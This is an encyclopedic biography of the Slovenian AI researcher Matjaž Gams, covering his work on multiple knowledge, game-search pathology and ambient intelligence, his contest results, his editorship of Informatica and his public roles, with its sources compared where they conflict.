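# Matjaž Gams: career, work and public views of a Slovenian AI researcher

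## Education and early research in Ljubljana, 1978 to 2003

Matjaž Gams, born in Ljubljana in 1954, is a Slovenian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute, the country's largest research institute. He headed its Department of Intelligent Systems from 2004 to 2024 and has long edited the computing journal Informatica. His main theoretical claim, which he calls the principle of multiple knowledge, is that several interacting models or representations generally do better than the best single one.

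AI research in Slovenia began in 1972 in the computer science department of the Jožef Stefan Institute, according to the institute's online history of the field. The institute formally set up an AI group in 1979 and turned it into a laboratory in 1985, and the University of Ljubljana opened its own laboratory in 1981. Ivan Bratko led both groups. Their early work dealt with heuristic search (which uses rules of thumb to skip most of the possibilities) and computer chess. Gams published his first article in a scientific journal with Bratko. Most of the evidence for these years comes from Gams's own papers and publication lists or from organizations he belongs to, and it contains a few contradictions about dates and titles.

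The earliest item in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Personal bibliography for the period 1973-2004* (2020) is a magazine article on how ants find their way. Gams took his first degree at the University of Ljubljana in 1978 with a thesis on generating chess endgames, according to *Matjaž Gams*, a short biography from the Slovenian Academy of Engineering (IAS). His paper with Bratko, *Računalniško regeneriranje popolnih strategij za šahovske končnice* (1978), concerns perfect strategies for endgames, which give a best move for every position that can arise.

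The two men followed it in 1982 with an analysis of errors in minimax, the standard method in game-playing programs. A minimax program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and works back on the assumption that each side picks its best move. The estimates contain errors, and in simple mathematical models those errors grow on the way back, so looking further ahead should make play worse, but in real games it makes play better. Gams was still working on this discrepancy two decades later. In *Minimaks in napaka pri ocenjevanju položajev*, Luštrek and Gams (2003) took the practical success of minimax as proof that the mathematical model was deficient and tested additions meant to repair it.

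Sources give two titles for Gams's 1981 master's thesis. The Chess Programming Wiki page *Matjaž Gams* lists it as "Reasoning in Electric Circuits", while the Slovene title in the institute's bibliography translates as "Representation and use of knowledge in systems for interaction with the user". Both titles probably describe the same work, since Gams and Bratko published a paper in 1984 on a circuit-analysis program that explains its reasoning.

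The doctorate is harder to date. The academy and the wiki both give 1989, and the academy describes the subject as the use of multiple models in machine learning. However, *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge* (Gams and Križman, 1991) lists the thesis under 1987, with a slightly different English title. The institute's bibliography includes the master's thesis but no doctoral dissertation. 1989 is the safer date, because the 1991 paper is unreliable on years and gives the thesis as "78" in its body text.

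### The principle of multiple knowledge

The principle came from work on classification, in which a program builds a model from past cases with known answers, such as patients with confirmed diagnoses, and uses it to label new cases. In the 1980s, researchers normally built a single model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Gams and Križman pointed out that people facing a hard problem, by contrast, form groups of experts and check results independently. They also cited a keyword search of 50,000 abstracts from ten years of AI literature, in which only a few touched on using multiple, partly contradictory knowledge to improve performance.

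Their principle is that building and using several knowledge bases is generally better than using one, as long as they cooperate reasonably. For this, each method should be good on its own and the methods should differ to a sensible degree, but the user has to find a combination that works. Any combination that fails can be called unreasonable, so the principle is closer to a rule of thumb than a law.

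For example, three classifiers that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly can do better by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err on the same questions, accuracy stays at 70%. If three independent classifiers are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

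Gams and Križman studied the same question by simulation. Each artificial method answered 10,000 tasks at random and was right about half the time. At that accuracy, a plain vote gains nothing, but attaching a confidence score to each answer helped. In one run, the score was tied to correctness in only a tenth of the cases, and the system chose the answer with the highest score. Two methods together were right 52.3% of the time, five 54.5% and thirty 55.7%. Across more than 2,000 such tests, combining methods improved accuracy when confidence tracked accuracy, no method was much worse than the best, and the methods were not too similar. The gain was most noticeable with two to five methods.

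The tests on real data gave less clear results. Over three years Gams compared about 20 AI and statistical systems on two sets of medical records, from 150 lymphography patients and 339 patients with primary tumours. He then combined the two best methods, one from AI and one from statistics, in a program named GINESYS. It had the highest accuracy in all but three of 164 averages, each taken over ten runs. Its margin over the runner-up was typically about one percentage point, against a standard deviation of around five, and was not significant in a t-test on single runs. Gams and Križman acknowledged this and based their case on how regularly the advantage appeared. That regularity is some evidence for GINESYS, although all 164 averages came from the same two small data sets, on which the two methods it combined had already proved the best.

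They also reworked a textbook problem in which a program must learn what an arch is from four examples. The well-known program FOIL had produced one rule, that blocks A, B and C form an arch if B supports A and does not touch C. GINESYS found a second rule, with C as the support, that fitted the examples equally well. A person would merge the two and require both pillars to carry the top. Here, having several solutions shows the user that the examples do not settle the definition of an arch, a benefit unrelated to accuracy.

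In its general form, the principle is close to what machine learning now calls ensemble learning. Bagging, boosting and random forests all train many models and combine their outputs. They usually succeed when the models are decent individually and make different mistakes, which matches the conditions for success in the 1991 simulations. The general claim has held up well, though it was one of several early statements of the idea. Gams and Križman cite work from 1987 that grew a separate decision tree for each class, and work from 1989 that grew ten trees with different starting attributes. Both achieved better accuracy than a single tree.

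A few years later, in *Strong vs. Weak AI*, Gams (1995) went further. He distinguished a "general" thesis, essentially the one above, from a "strong" thesis that multiple semantic models are a necessary part of intelligence in any machine or being. He explicitly said that they are not sufficient and that other conditions must also hold. He compared the principle to Heisenberg's in physics, as a line between two kinds of system. Heisenberg's principle involves a quantity that physicists can measure, but the strong thesis has no agreed way to count how many models a system contains.

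Gams drew support from theoretical work on learning, which had shown that a combined system can match or outperform the best single one. His own average-case analysis suggested that the combining step needs a success rate of only around 0.6 to bring an improvement. He also drew analogies with groups of experts, which outperform single experts, and with the brain, where research on split-brain patients and on competition between groups of neurons points to multiplicity. He named the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics as a possible theoretical background. The results on learning apply only to the general thesis. The strong thesis rests on the analogies alone, and a brain built from many interacting parts does not show that every intelligent system must be built that way.

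The "paradox" in the title of Gams's book *Weak intelligence: Through the principle and paradox of multiple knowledge* (2001) most likely refers to a puzzle already present in the 1995 paper. Several models can always be merged into a single model that performs just as well, but Gams held that, in general, one cannot learn that single model without first building the several. These claims do not contradict each other, because whether a model exists and whether a learning procedure will find it are separate questions. Present-day practice supports the first claim, since engineers routinely train one network to imitate an ensemble. The second is an empirical generalisation about learning methods, and Gams's support for it came from the methods of his day.

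In the 245-page book, Gams shifted the emphasis from the number of models to the interactions between them, claiming that most thinking power comes from interactions between multiple subprocesses. In an online summary, also titled *Weak Intelligence*, he drew a parallel with the human genome, where surprisingly few genes determine so much that the power must lie in how they interact. He reported that a common reaction at conferences was that everybody knows more heads know more and nothing follows from it. He answered that a great deal follows, since computers would need a different design before they could think, and a human being would be a "society of minds", in the phrase of the American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, instead of a single identity. These consequences depend on the strong thesis and do not follow from the claim that voting improves accuracy.

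### Strong and weak AI

The terms "strong" and "weak" AI come from the philosopher John Searle, who used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Gams adapted the terms in his 1995 paper, where strong AI is the thesis that purely algorithmic processes can produce intelligence regardless of technology or architecture, and weak AI is the denial of that thesis, together with a willingness to borrow from neuroscience, philosophy and physics. He admitted that a couple of years earlier his own views had been much like those he was attacking.

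Gams first discussed two very large projects. Japan's Fifth Generation programme had tried to build a new kind of computer around logic programming. CYC, which Doug Lenat started in the United States in 1984, aimed to write down common-sense knowledge as logical sentences; by 1995 it held about a million assertions, and Lenat and a colleague had estimated that it would need at least ten million. Gams judged that neither project could have led to intelligence, because each relied on a single, formal approach. The Polish logician Witold Marciszewski examined a later version of the paper in *A Debate on Strong AI* (1998) and found the inference too quick. He argued that the projects used a logic that mathematicians happened to develop, so their failure leaves open whether another logic, perhaps the one at work in the brain, would succeed. The objection is fair, and it applies to any argument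 from the failure of particular projects to the failure of a whole approach.

Gams also relied on the observation that computers had become enormously faster without becoming at all intelligent. But strong AI never promised intelligence from speed alone. As Gams himself described the position, intelligence takes fast hardware, enough memory and a program, and the right program might have been missing. He repeated the observation nearly two decades later in *Alan Turing, Turing Machines and Stronger* (Gams, 2013), writing that computers had improved by a factor of 100,000 in 20 years while human questioners could unmask them as easily as before. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, have since made that premise outdated.

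The physicist Roger Penrose made a more technical argument. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a sentence that the system cannot prove. Penrose argued that people can nevertheless see that the sentence is true, so human thought must involve something no algorithm can do. Critics replied that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that for complicated systems. Gams set out both sides at length and called Penrose's version an interesting but unproven hypothesis, though he thought several attempts to disprove it had failed.

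The principle itself faces an objection from a basic result of computer science. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. By the Church-Turing thesis, it can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and one such machine can imitate any number of others working in parallel, so it is unclear why multiplicity would matter. In 1995 Gams offered a compromise in which an intelligent program might run on an ordinary Turing machine, as long as the program was multiple on the inside. He also said that a single-model system with truly intelligent behaviour would refute him. This test is clear but hard to apply, because a large language model is both one trained network and a great many components working together, and his principle contains no rule for deciding which description counts.

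By the turn of the century Gams had taken a bolder position. His 2002 paper, *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine*, discussed whether a Turing machine can model the mind. It replied to Dunlop's (2000) review of *Mind Versus Computer*, a 1997 collection that Gams edited with M. Paprzycki and X. Wu. Gams gave the reasoning behind the paper's title in his summary of the 2001 book. He answered the objection that many machines reduce to one by arguing that the essential difference lies in several programs interacting. He drew on the computer scientist Peter Wegner, who held that interaction is more powerful than algorithms because a program that keeps exchanging information with an open world does something a closed calculation cannot. In 2013 Gams represented this as a "Multiple Turing Machine", two universal machines that rewrite each other's programs while taking in information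 from outside.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, rejected Wegner's argument that interaction machines overcome the limits of Turing machines. Two machines that rewrite each other's programs still follow rules, so a single Turing machine can simulate them both, and it can record outside messages on its tape as they arrive. If those messages contain answers that no machine could compute, the extra power comes from outside, and an ordinary Turing machine given the same messages would do as well. Gams came close to conceding this in 2013 when he noted that even a Turing machine can solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop) if it receives additional information. He maintained that humans manage without such help but did not demonstrate this, and people cannot in general tell whether a program that searches for a counterexample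 to an unsolved conjecture will ever stop.

The "may not be" in Gams's title is defensible on a more modest reading. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland argues that Alan Turing never claimed his machines could compute everything that any machine can, and describes imaginary machines that can compute more. Claiming that brains, or programs on the internet, actually are such machines goes much further, and Gams acknowledged in 2013 that no such machine exists in the physical world.

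### From theory to working systems

Gams also built practical software. In the 1980s he worked on printed-circuit design and on an expert system for bank liquidity. In the 1990s he and Neda Karba, a former doctoral student, applied combined reasoning systems to process control, including at an iron and steel works.

Gams's best-documented application for the general public was for job-seekers. According to his entry in SICRIS, the national research register, he led a project on an employment information system for the internet from January 1997 to December 1999. Papers in the Jožef Stefan Institute's list of his publications describe its counterpart, EMA, as an "intelligent employment agent", and later versions had a natural-language interface and could speak Slovene. The institute's history dates EMA to 1996, so a first version probably came before the funded project. The speech work continued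 with Tomaž Šef, another of Gams's doctoral students, in Govorec ("Speaker"), a Slovene text-to-speech system. From 1999 to 2003, Gams headed a national research programme on intelligent systems.

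## Head of the Department of Intelligent Systems, 2004 to 2024

From 1999 to 2003, Gams led one of the two research programmes in the institute's AI department. Nada Lavrač led the other, on intelligent data analysis, computational logic and linguistics, according to SICRIS's *Department of Intelligent Systems*. In 2004 the institute reorganised the department and a Computer Technologies Laboratory into two new departments. Lavrač took over Knowledge Technologies and Gams Intelligent Systems, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *AI Slovenia*. Gams's department kept the old department's name, so many accounts treat the old and new departments as one.

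Sources give different dates for when Bratko stopped leading the old department. Kapitanovič (2023), introducing a joint interview with the two men in the newspaper Delo, wrote that Bratko led it until 2002 and that Gams later succeeded him. Bratko's University of Ljubljana staff profile, *prof. dr. Ivan Bratko*, also gives 2002, but Academia Europaea's *Ivan Bratko* lists him as head from 1996 to 2004. None of these sources names anyone else as head for the two years in between. Gams's CV at the Jožef Stefan Institute lists him only as deputy head of the old department, and Lavrač's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a research group inside it until 2003 but does not list her as head of the department. Bratko may have kept the title until the reorganisation, or a deputy may have stood in. Gams's starting date is certain in either case, because the department he headed did not exist before 2004.

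Mitja Luštrek, a former doctoral student of Gams, says in his Jožef Stefan Institute biography that he has headed the department since 2024, and the institute's *Intelligent Systems E9* also lists him as head. The IAS biography and Gams's own page at the institute still list Gams as head, but both are out of date.

### Agents, speech and ambient intelligence

In its early years the new department worked on a wide range of subjects, including agents, which are programs that act on their own and interact with other programs or people. Andraž Bežek, another of Gams's doctoral students, worked on MASDA, an algorithm that infers a team's strategy from a record of its members' actions and basic knowledge of the game. The department tested it on RoboCup robot football and on a smaller game in which three players keep the ball away from two, and judged the tests successful in the Jožef Stefan Institute's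 *Annual Report 2006* (2006). Bežek, Gams and Bratko presented the work at an international conference on agents that year.

The department's entry in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Annual Report 2007* (2007) also makes the much larger claim that the ability to interact makes agents "in principle, potentially stronger than universal Turing machines". This is Gams's thesis from his 2001 book. MASDA does not support it, since the algorithm runs on an ordinary computer.

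The speech work had more direct public use. Written Slovene does not normally mark stress, so a program has to work out where the stress falls before it can pronounce a word. Šef and Gams published a method in 2004 for deriving stress rules from data. The department and the company Amebis then produced a new version of Govorec, a text-to-speech system that the department described in 2006 as the only widely available commercial one for Slovene. In December 2006 the institute, Amebis and the national broadcaster gave blind and partially sighted people a free program that read out teletext news and refreshed it every minute. The department valued its share of the gift at €40,000.

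Gams also led applied projects for the state and industry. SICRIS lists him as head of a biometric security project from 2006 to 2007 and of "The commander's right hand" from 2007 to 2009. Over the same years, the department developed a supervisory system for the Ministry of Defence and helped adapt a virtual adviser for people filling in tax forms.

In 2006, the department's list of main research areas did not include ambient intelligence, which is computing built into homes, clothing and devices that senses people and responds to them. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Annual Report 2008* (2008) listed it first. The change began with a feasibility study of an "intelligent home" for the telephone company Telekom Slovenije, and Gams led the follow-up project from 2007 to 2009. By 2010 the department was working on Confidence, a European project meant to help old people live alone for longer.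 According to the institute's *Annual Report 2010* (2010), the system was to detect falls and changes in behaviour that might point to a health problem.

Gams's colleagues produced some of the department's best-known results. Andrej Bratko and Bogdan Filipič worked on a spam-filtering method that went into the widely used filter CRM114. Filipič's group also developed evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by imitating natural selection, and applied them to steel casting. The department shared its main long-term research programme with the University of Ljubljana. Slovenia's research agency named it one of the country's best programmes for 2005, making it the first computer science programme to be chosen. Ivan Bratko led the programme until 2014, and Blaž Zupan has led it since.

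### From sensor readings to an alarm

Many fall detectors, including some of the department's, use accelerometers, small sensors that measure acceleration along three axes many times a second. The department won the 2013 EvAAL contest with an entry that used two accelerometers, one on the abdomen and one on the thigh.

The first step is to combine the three readings into one number, the overall acceleration a = √(x² + y² + z²). When a person stands or lies still, a is about 1 g, the pull of gravity. During a fall it drops towards zero for a moment and then jumps to several g on impact.

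The direction of the readings also indicates posture. If the z axis runs along the body, a motionless wearer's tilt from the vertical is the angle whose cosine is z/a, which is near 0° when upright and near 90° when lying flat. A sensor on the abdomen alone has trouble distinguishing standing from sitting because the trunk is upright in both. The thigh sensor can usually tell them apart because the thigh is vertical when standing and horizontal when sitting.

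The program then splits the stream into short windows and assigns an activity to each. Fixed rules can identify clear postures. For the rest, a classifier trained on recordings of people doing known activities uses features such as average tilt and how much the acceleration varies to pick the most likely label.

In the last step, the program reports a fall if a large spike comes just before a horizontal posture. It needs both signs because dropping heavily into a chair produces a spike but leaves the trunk upright, while going to bed leaves the wearer horizontal without much of a spike. Waiting to see whether the person gets up again would reduce false alarms but delay help. A rule like this can also miss someone who slides slowly to the floor.

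The department later worked on warning of falls before they happen. In 2023, Primož Kocuvan, Gams and two colleagues published a comparison of wristband and phone accelerometers for predicting falls from irregularities in a person's walk, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute.

### Competition prizes

The EvAAL contest tested systems for monitoring people at home. The IAS biography lists the 2013 result as first place for recognising activities and falls, and Gams's home page at the Jožef Stefan Institute also lists it as a victory.

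Entrants in the 2018 Sussex-Huawei challenge had to tell from a phone's motion and pressure sensors whether its owner was still, walking, running, cycling, or travelling by car, bus, train or underground. The academy credits the department with first and second place. Only two of the 19 entries scored above 90% on the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false ones. The winning entry combined deep neural networks with older machine-learning methods, and the title of the team's paper includes the phrase "multiple knowledge". This is probably the best practical evidence for Gams's principle, although it supports only the general thesis and not the strong one.

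The Tricorder contest offered prizes for a portable device that could diagnose a range of conditions at home. The academy's entry lists the 2014 result as "1st cont. Europe", a regional placing for a home health system. An American team, Final Frontier Medical Devices, won the contest itself in 2017.

In 2021 the department came second in the XPRIZE pandemic contest, behind a team from Valencia. Teams had to predict COVID-19 case numbers around the world and then recommend combinations of measures, such as closing schools, that kept both infections and costs down. Gams puts the second prize at US$250,000. The method the department later published combined a standard model of how an epidemic spreads with machine learning to make the forecasts, then searched for plans that no other plan beat on both infections and cost at once.

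These were team results, and the author lists give some idea of who did what. The department's 2023 paper on choosing measures against COVID-19 has twelve authors, with Vito Janko first and Gams and Luštrek last. Gams and Luštrek are also listed together, after seven others, on a 2022 paper about the later Sussex-Huawei challenges of 2019 and 2020. In computing, the first author has usually done most of the work, while the last places often go to senior staff. Luštrek had headed the department's ambient intelligence group since 2011, so he was the senior researcher closest to the two activity-recognition contests. Gams most likely contributed by building up the department, finding the money, supervising and supplying some of the ideas.

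### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Gams contributed more directly to the theory of game search. With Luštrek, he returned to the puzzle about minimax that he and Bratko had tackled in 1982. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, the American computer scientist Dana Nau recalled finding an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions worse, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology.

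A small model shows how it can happen. Suppose that every position is either won or lost for the player to move, that there are always two possible moves, and that the program misjudges one position in ten. It now looks one move ahead:

- If both moves lose, the program wrongly sees a win whenever it misjudges either of the resulting positions. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- If exactly one move wins, the program misses the win when it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
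- If both moves win, it has to misjudge both, a chance of 0.1² = 0.01.

The overall error depends on how common each case is. A position is won unless both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so if the share of won positions, w, is the same at every depth, then w = 1 − w², which gives w ≈ 0.618. Therefore 38.2% of positions are lost, 47.2% have one winning move and 14.6% have two. The average error after one move of lookahead is 0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01, or about 11.7%, which is higher than the error with no lookahead. Looking a second move ahead raises the error to 14.1%.

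The model assumes that positions reached from the same point are unrelated. But in chess, a player who is a rook up after one move is usually a rook up after the alternatives too. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes this dependence between nearby positions as the most common explanation for why the pathology does not occur in real games, and credits the idea to Bratko and Gams's 1982 paper, among others.

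That explains why searching deeper does no harm, but not why it helps. In *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* ("Why search deeper?"), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007) proposed that it helps because the estimates for neighbouring positions interact, so that their maximum or minimum has a smaller error than the estimates themselves. For example, if two positions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate has a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/π), or about 0.83. It is also too high by 0.56 on average, but this does not change the ranking of moves if all of them are overestimated by the same amount. When one position is far better than the other, the program uses the better position's estimate with its full error, so accuracy does not improve.

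Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, studied together three factors that earlier work had mostly taken one at a time. The first is branching, the number of moves available. More moves make it more likely that a single bad estimate will rank highest, and with five losing moves in the model above, the error rises from 19% to 41%. The second is granularity, the number of different values the evaluation can take. A coarse scale hides small differences between positions. The third is similarity between neighbouring positions, which reduces the error as just described. Pathology is therefore most likely with many moves, a coarse evaluation and dissimilar neighbours.

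In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tested such predictions outside the models. They ran simulations on several kinds of artificial game tree, then experiments on two chess endgames, the board game kalah with modified rules, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. The experiments showed the same trends as the simulations, and all three games had situations in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

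The pathology was more common than researchers had thought. But the finding concerns particular situations, and deeper search still improves play over a whole game of chess. Gams is the last of the five authors, after Nau, Luštrek, Austin Parker and Bratko. His work on the pathology goes back to the 1982 analysis, and he supervised the doctorate in which Luštrek developed much of the later theory.

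### Teaching, mentoring and publications

Gams taught part-time at the University of Ljubljana from 1983, first as an assistant. He became an assistant professor in 1991 and an associate professor in 1996, according to his CV, and a full professor in 2011, according to the IAS. He also spent three months in 2002 as a visiting professor in Zweibrücken, Germany. Kapitanovič reports that Gams has taught at 12 faculties.

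He began teaching at the Jožef Stefan International Postgraduate School, which gives master's and doctoral courses, with a four-hour lecture on 18 November 2004. The latest lectures on his course page, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Inteligentni sistemi and robotika*, are dated 26 November and 2 December 2025, so he kept teaching after he gave up the headship. His subjects have included intelligent systems and agents, cognitive science, business intelligence and ambient intelligence. He often teaches each level for only one or two afternoons a year. To pass, students must write a paper for a conference or journal and discuss it with him.

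Most of these classes were probably small. In May 2017 Gams recorded nine listeners for ambient intelligence, but a lecture on superintelligence a month earlier drew 120. His list of exam questions for 2025 covers the types of agents, Moore's law, the Turing test and ways to check information in an age of fake news. It also includes the theory of multiple knowledge and its relevance to large language models.

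SICRIS lists ten junior researchers, or publicly funded trainees, whom Gams mentored between 1987 and 2022. Eight were doctoral students (Karba, Šef, Bežek, Aleksander Pivk, Luštrek, Boštjan Kaluža, Martin Gjoreski and Tine Kolenik), and two were working towards master's degrees. The register dates Luštrek's training from January 2003 to June 2007, but Luštrek gives 2002 as the year he joined the institute as a junior researcher. The list covers only this funding scheme, so Gams may have supervised other students.

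Counts of his publications vary widely depending on what they include. In March 2023 Kapitanovič reported 160 scientific articles and about 1,000 publications in all. On an undated page at the Jožef Stefan Institute, Gams claims over 900 publications, 1,400 entries in the national library catalogue COBISS and seven patents or patent applications. By late December 2025 SICRIS listed 1,798 items under his name, more than three times as many as for anyone else in the department. The catalogue also includes magazine articles, reports and edited volumes, so the total is a better measure of activity than of research output.

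Citation databases are more selective. On 10 November 2025, SICRIS linked Gams to 127 records in Web of Science, with 2,063 citations, and 191 in Scopus, with 3,491. Without self-citations, the counts are 1,857 and 3,134. The register's separate count for the last ten years is 2,894, so most of the citations are recent. Many of his papers from his time as head have long author lists, so the totals reflect the department's work as well as his own.

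## Informatica, the professional societies and public office

Gams's main editorial work is for Informatica, which began in Ljubljana in 1977. The Jožef Stefan Institute published it at first, according to Informatica's *About the Journal*. The Slovenian Society Informatika, a professional association with about 300 members, publishes it now. The journal became fully international and switched to English with volume 17, which would have been 1993, counting back from volume 42 in 2018.

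In a short autobiography in Informacijska družba's *Legende računalništva in informatike* (2022), Gams writes that he was an associate executive editor of *Informatica* for many years and has been executive editor since 2017. He gives no starting year for the earlier post. He believes only Anton P. Železnikar has been an editor there longer.

The masthead of Informatica's 2018 special issue, *AI in Slovenia*, lists Gams as "Executive Editor – Editor in Chief" and Železnikar as editor emeritus. In 2026 the journal's *Contact / Journal Help* page lists Gams as managing editor. This is almost certainly the same job, since the managing editor's e-mail address begins with "editor-in-chief". He deals with editorial decisions and with whether a paper suits the journal. He also receives complaints and appeals, so an author who wants to challenge a decision may have to write to the person who made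 it. Drago Torkar looks after the technical side, and Gams's former student Tine Kolenik runs a fast track for submissions.

Under the 2018 rules, a paper needed the approval of at least two referees from outside the author's country. Any member of the editorial board could take charge of a paper and appoint its referees, and the paper then carried that editor's name. The executive editors examined the reviews and kept a balance between countries. The journal now also checks submissions with iThenticate, which looks for text shared with other publications, and the editors assess the results. It publishes four issues a year and some online-only collections, all free to read, with financial support from the Slovenian research agency.

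Informatica's list of editorial board members does not reliably show who does the journal's work. In 2025 its *Editorial Masthead* still included the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who died in 2017, and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who died in 2015. The same page lists the people who reviewed papers in 2024, many of whom work at universities in India and elsewhere in Asia and Africa. More than two dozen give a company, such as Infosys or Intel, as their affiliation. The journal now relies on a much wider group than the European research community it described as its main field in 2018.

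### The societies

The Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society (SLAIS) dates from 1992. According to its list of officers, Gams was vice chair under Bratko until 1996 and chair from 1998 to 2002. He later served as an ordinary member of the executive board. The *SLAIS* page of EurAI, the European association to which the society belongs, lists him in that role under Sašo Džeroski, who was chair from 2018 to 2023. The society's *Contact & board* page also lists him on the board that took office on 30 March 2023 under Aleksander Sadikov. Members serve two years and can be extended for two more, so this term could last until March 2027.

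Gams also describes himself as a co-founder of ACM Slovenia, the national branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, and as its "(vice-)president" from 2008 to 2012. He lists himself as a co-founder and president of the Slovenian cognitive science society, a former representative in EurAI, and a representative on the AI committee of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. His claim to have chaired SLAIS matches that society's records, which makes the rest more credible, but he is the only source for the other titles and dates.

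In 1985 Gams and several colleagues, including Dušan Kodek and Boštjan Vilfan, published a small English-Slovene and Slovene-English computing dictionary. He puts the combined print run of the dictionary and two related lexicons at about 50,000 copies. By 2022 the dictionary had become a wiki with 12,000 terms, and he was still its main editor.

### The Information Society multiconference and its awards

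Every October the Information Society multiconference (Informacijska družba in Slovene) brings together about a dozen computing conferences in Ljubljana. The 25th took place in 2022, so the first was probably in 1998. *Konferenca Informacijska družba* (1999), a notice of that year's event, lists Gams as chair of the organising committee. He still held that post in 2025, when Mojca Ciglarič chaired the programme committee, according to Informacijska družba's *Slovenska konferenca o umetni inteligenci* (2025).

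Gams calls the event one of the largest of its kind in Europe, with a few hundred papers a year. The organisers reported about 200 presentations and 400 visitors for 2022. Two thirds of the 21 papers at the AI conference in 2025 came from Gams's own institute, the Jožef Stefan Institute. He and his two co-editors wrote that they would like to see more papers from other Slovenian institutions and from industry. Extended versions of selected papers are published in Informatica, which Gams is also involved in.

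The multiconference's main honour is the Michie-Turing award for lifetime achievement. Donald Michie was a British AI pioneer who had worked with Alan Turing, and Gams (2012) credits him with connecting Slovenian science to Turing. Information Society's *Award “Donald Michie and Alan Turing” for Life Achievements* lists winners going back to Železnikar in 2005, including Bratko in 2007. However, according to a foreword in StuCoSReC's *Proceedings of the 2015 2nd Student Computer Science Research Conference* (2015), the award in honour of Michie and Turing was about to be presented for the third time. The organisers therefore probably gave an existing prize its present name in 2013, just after the centenary of Turing's birth.

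Nobody can nominate themselves for the award. Members of the organising and programme committees propose candidates, and anyone present at their summer meeting can veto a name with a reasonable argument. A review board checks whether the remaining nominees are eligible, and then both committees vote by e-mail. Gams has never won it, but in 2019 and 2021 the members of his department received the multiconference's separate award for current achievements.

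The organisers also choose an "information strawberry" for the year's best system or service and an "information lemon" for the worst development. The 2025 strawberry went to GaMS, a Slovenian large language model. Despite its name, it is the work of Marko Robnik Šikonja, Domen Vreš, Simon Krek and their team. The lemon went to the lack of compulsory computing lessons in primary schools.

### The hall of fame

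Gams helped to create the "Legends of computing and informatics" hall of fame, which the multiconference started in 2022, and is himself a member. He and Borut Žalik edited the first volume and wrote in its foreword that the profession should honour its own people without politics or ideology, and record their careers.

Candidates can nominate themselves, and they submit a paper of two to four pages about their achievements. The programme committee then votes. A candidate enters the hall of fame with more votes for than against, unless it has reached its limit for the year. Winners of the Michie-Turing award get in without a vote. An election commission checks each ballot to prevent people from voting for themselves.

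All eleven people who presented their careers in the 2022 volume received the title of legend that year. Nine of them also appear in the volume's list of 39 programme committee members. Two, Tomaž Kalin and Franc Solina, had already won the Michie-Turing award and did not need votes. The other seven, including Gams, belonged to the committee that decided on their admission. They could not vote for themselves but could vote for one another. The 2026 call for candidates in Informacijska družba's *Legende računalništva in informatike* (2026) allows existing legends to propose newcomers and vote on them. The title is a sign of Gams's standing among colleagues, several of whom he works with, but it is not an independent assessment of his research.

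The awards get some attention elsewhere. The University of Maribor covered the 2024 prizes on its news page in *Award Ceremony at Information Society 2024* (Planinšek, 2024), which named Žalik as the Michie-Turing winner and two others as new legends.

In his candidacy paper, Gams conceded that others had achieved more than he had in each individual field, sometimes much more. He named Bratko and Džeroski as examples of researchers with a higher h-index, a measure based on how often other papers cite someone's work. His case for admission rested on the breadth of his work. In the same paper, he credited Luštrek with leading the team in the XPRIZE pandemic contest and himself with suggesting some new algorithms. The reference list dates his doctoral dissertation to 1988, so he may have finished it that year and received the degree in 1989.

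### The academies

Gams became a regular member of the Slovenian Academy of Engineering in 2014, according to the academy. He says he also co-founded it and was secretary of the academy and a related society, SATENA, for 11 years. The academy's profile of him mentions neither role. Both accounts could be true if he first joined as another type of member, since the academy also has extraordinary, corresponding and honorary members.

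Some accounts credit him with co-founding an "International Academy of Sciences". This is almost certainly a mistranslation of the name of the Engineering Academy of Slovenia. Its Slovene name is abbreviated IAS, which the academy also uses in English, as in its *The Slovenian Academy of Engineers has elected new members* (2025). The multiconference's 2022 foreword also calls the engineering academy Slovenia's "second national academy", which is how the supposed international academy is described too.

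In 2024 the European Academy of Sciences and Arts elected Gams to its class for technical and environmental sciences. The academy is a learned society in Salzburg, founded in 1990 and independent of governments. It has about 2,000 members, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *Verica Trstenjak elected vice-president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts* (2025). Existing members can recommend new ones. The academy's *Annual Report 2024* lists Gams among about 80 people who joined his class that year. Another was Žiga Turk, a fellow legend from 2022.

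### National Council and union work

Gams served one term in the National Council, the upper chamber of Slovenia's parliament, whose members represent interest groups. He held its one seat for research. The engineering academy dates the start of his term to 2017, while Gams gives 2018. He was most likely elected in late 2017, since terms last five years and Radovan Stanislav Pejovnik won the seat in the election of 24 November 2022, according to the State Election Commission (DVK, 2022).

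He had held other public roles before that. By his account, he joined a council on computers in schools and a government strategic council for the information society in 2000 and 2001. He was also a vice-president of SVIZ, the trade union for education, science and culture, and headed its section for universities and research institutes for at least two four-year terms. There he campaigned for teachers and researchers to have the same status and pay as doctors.

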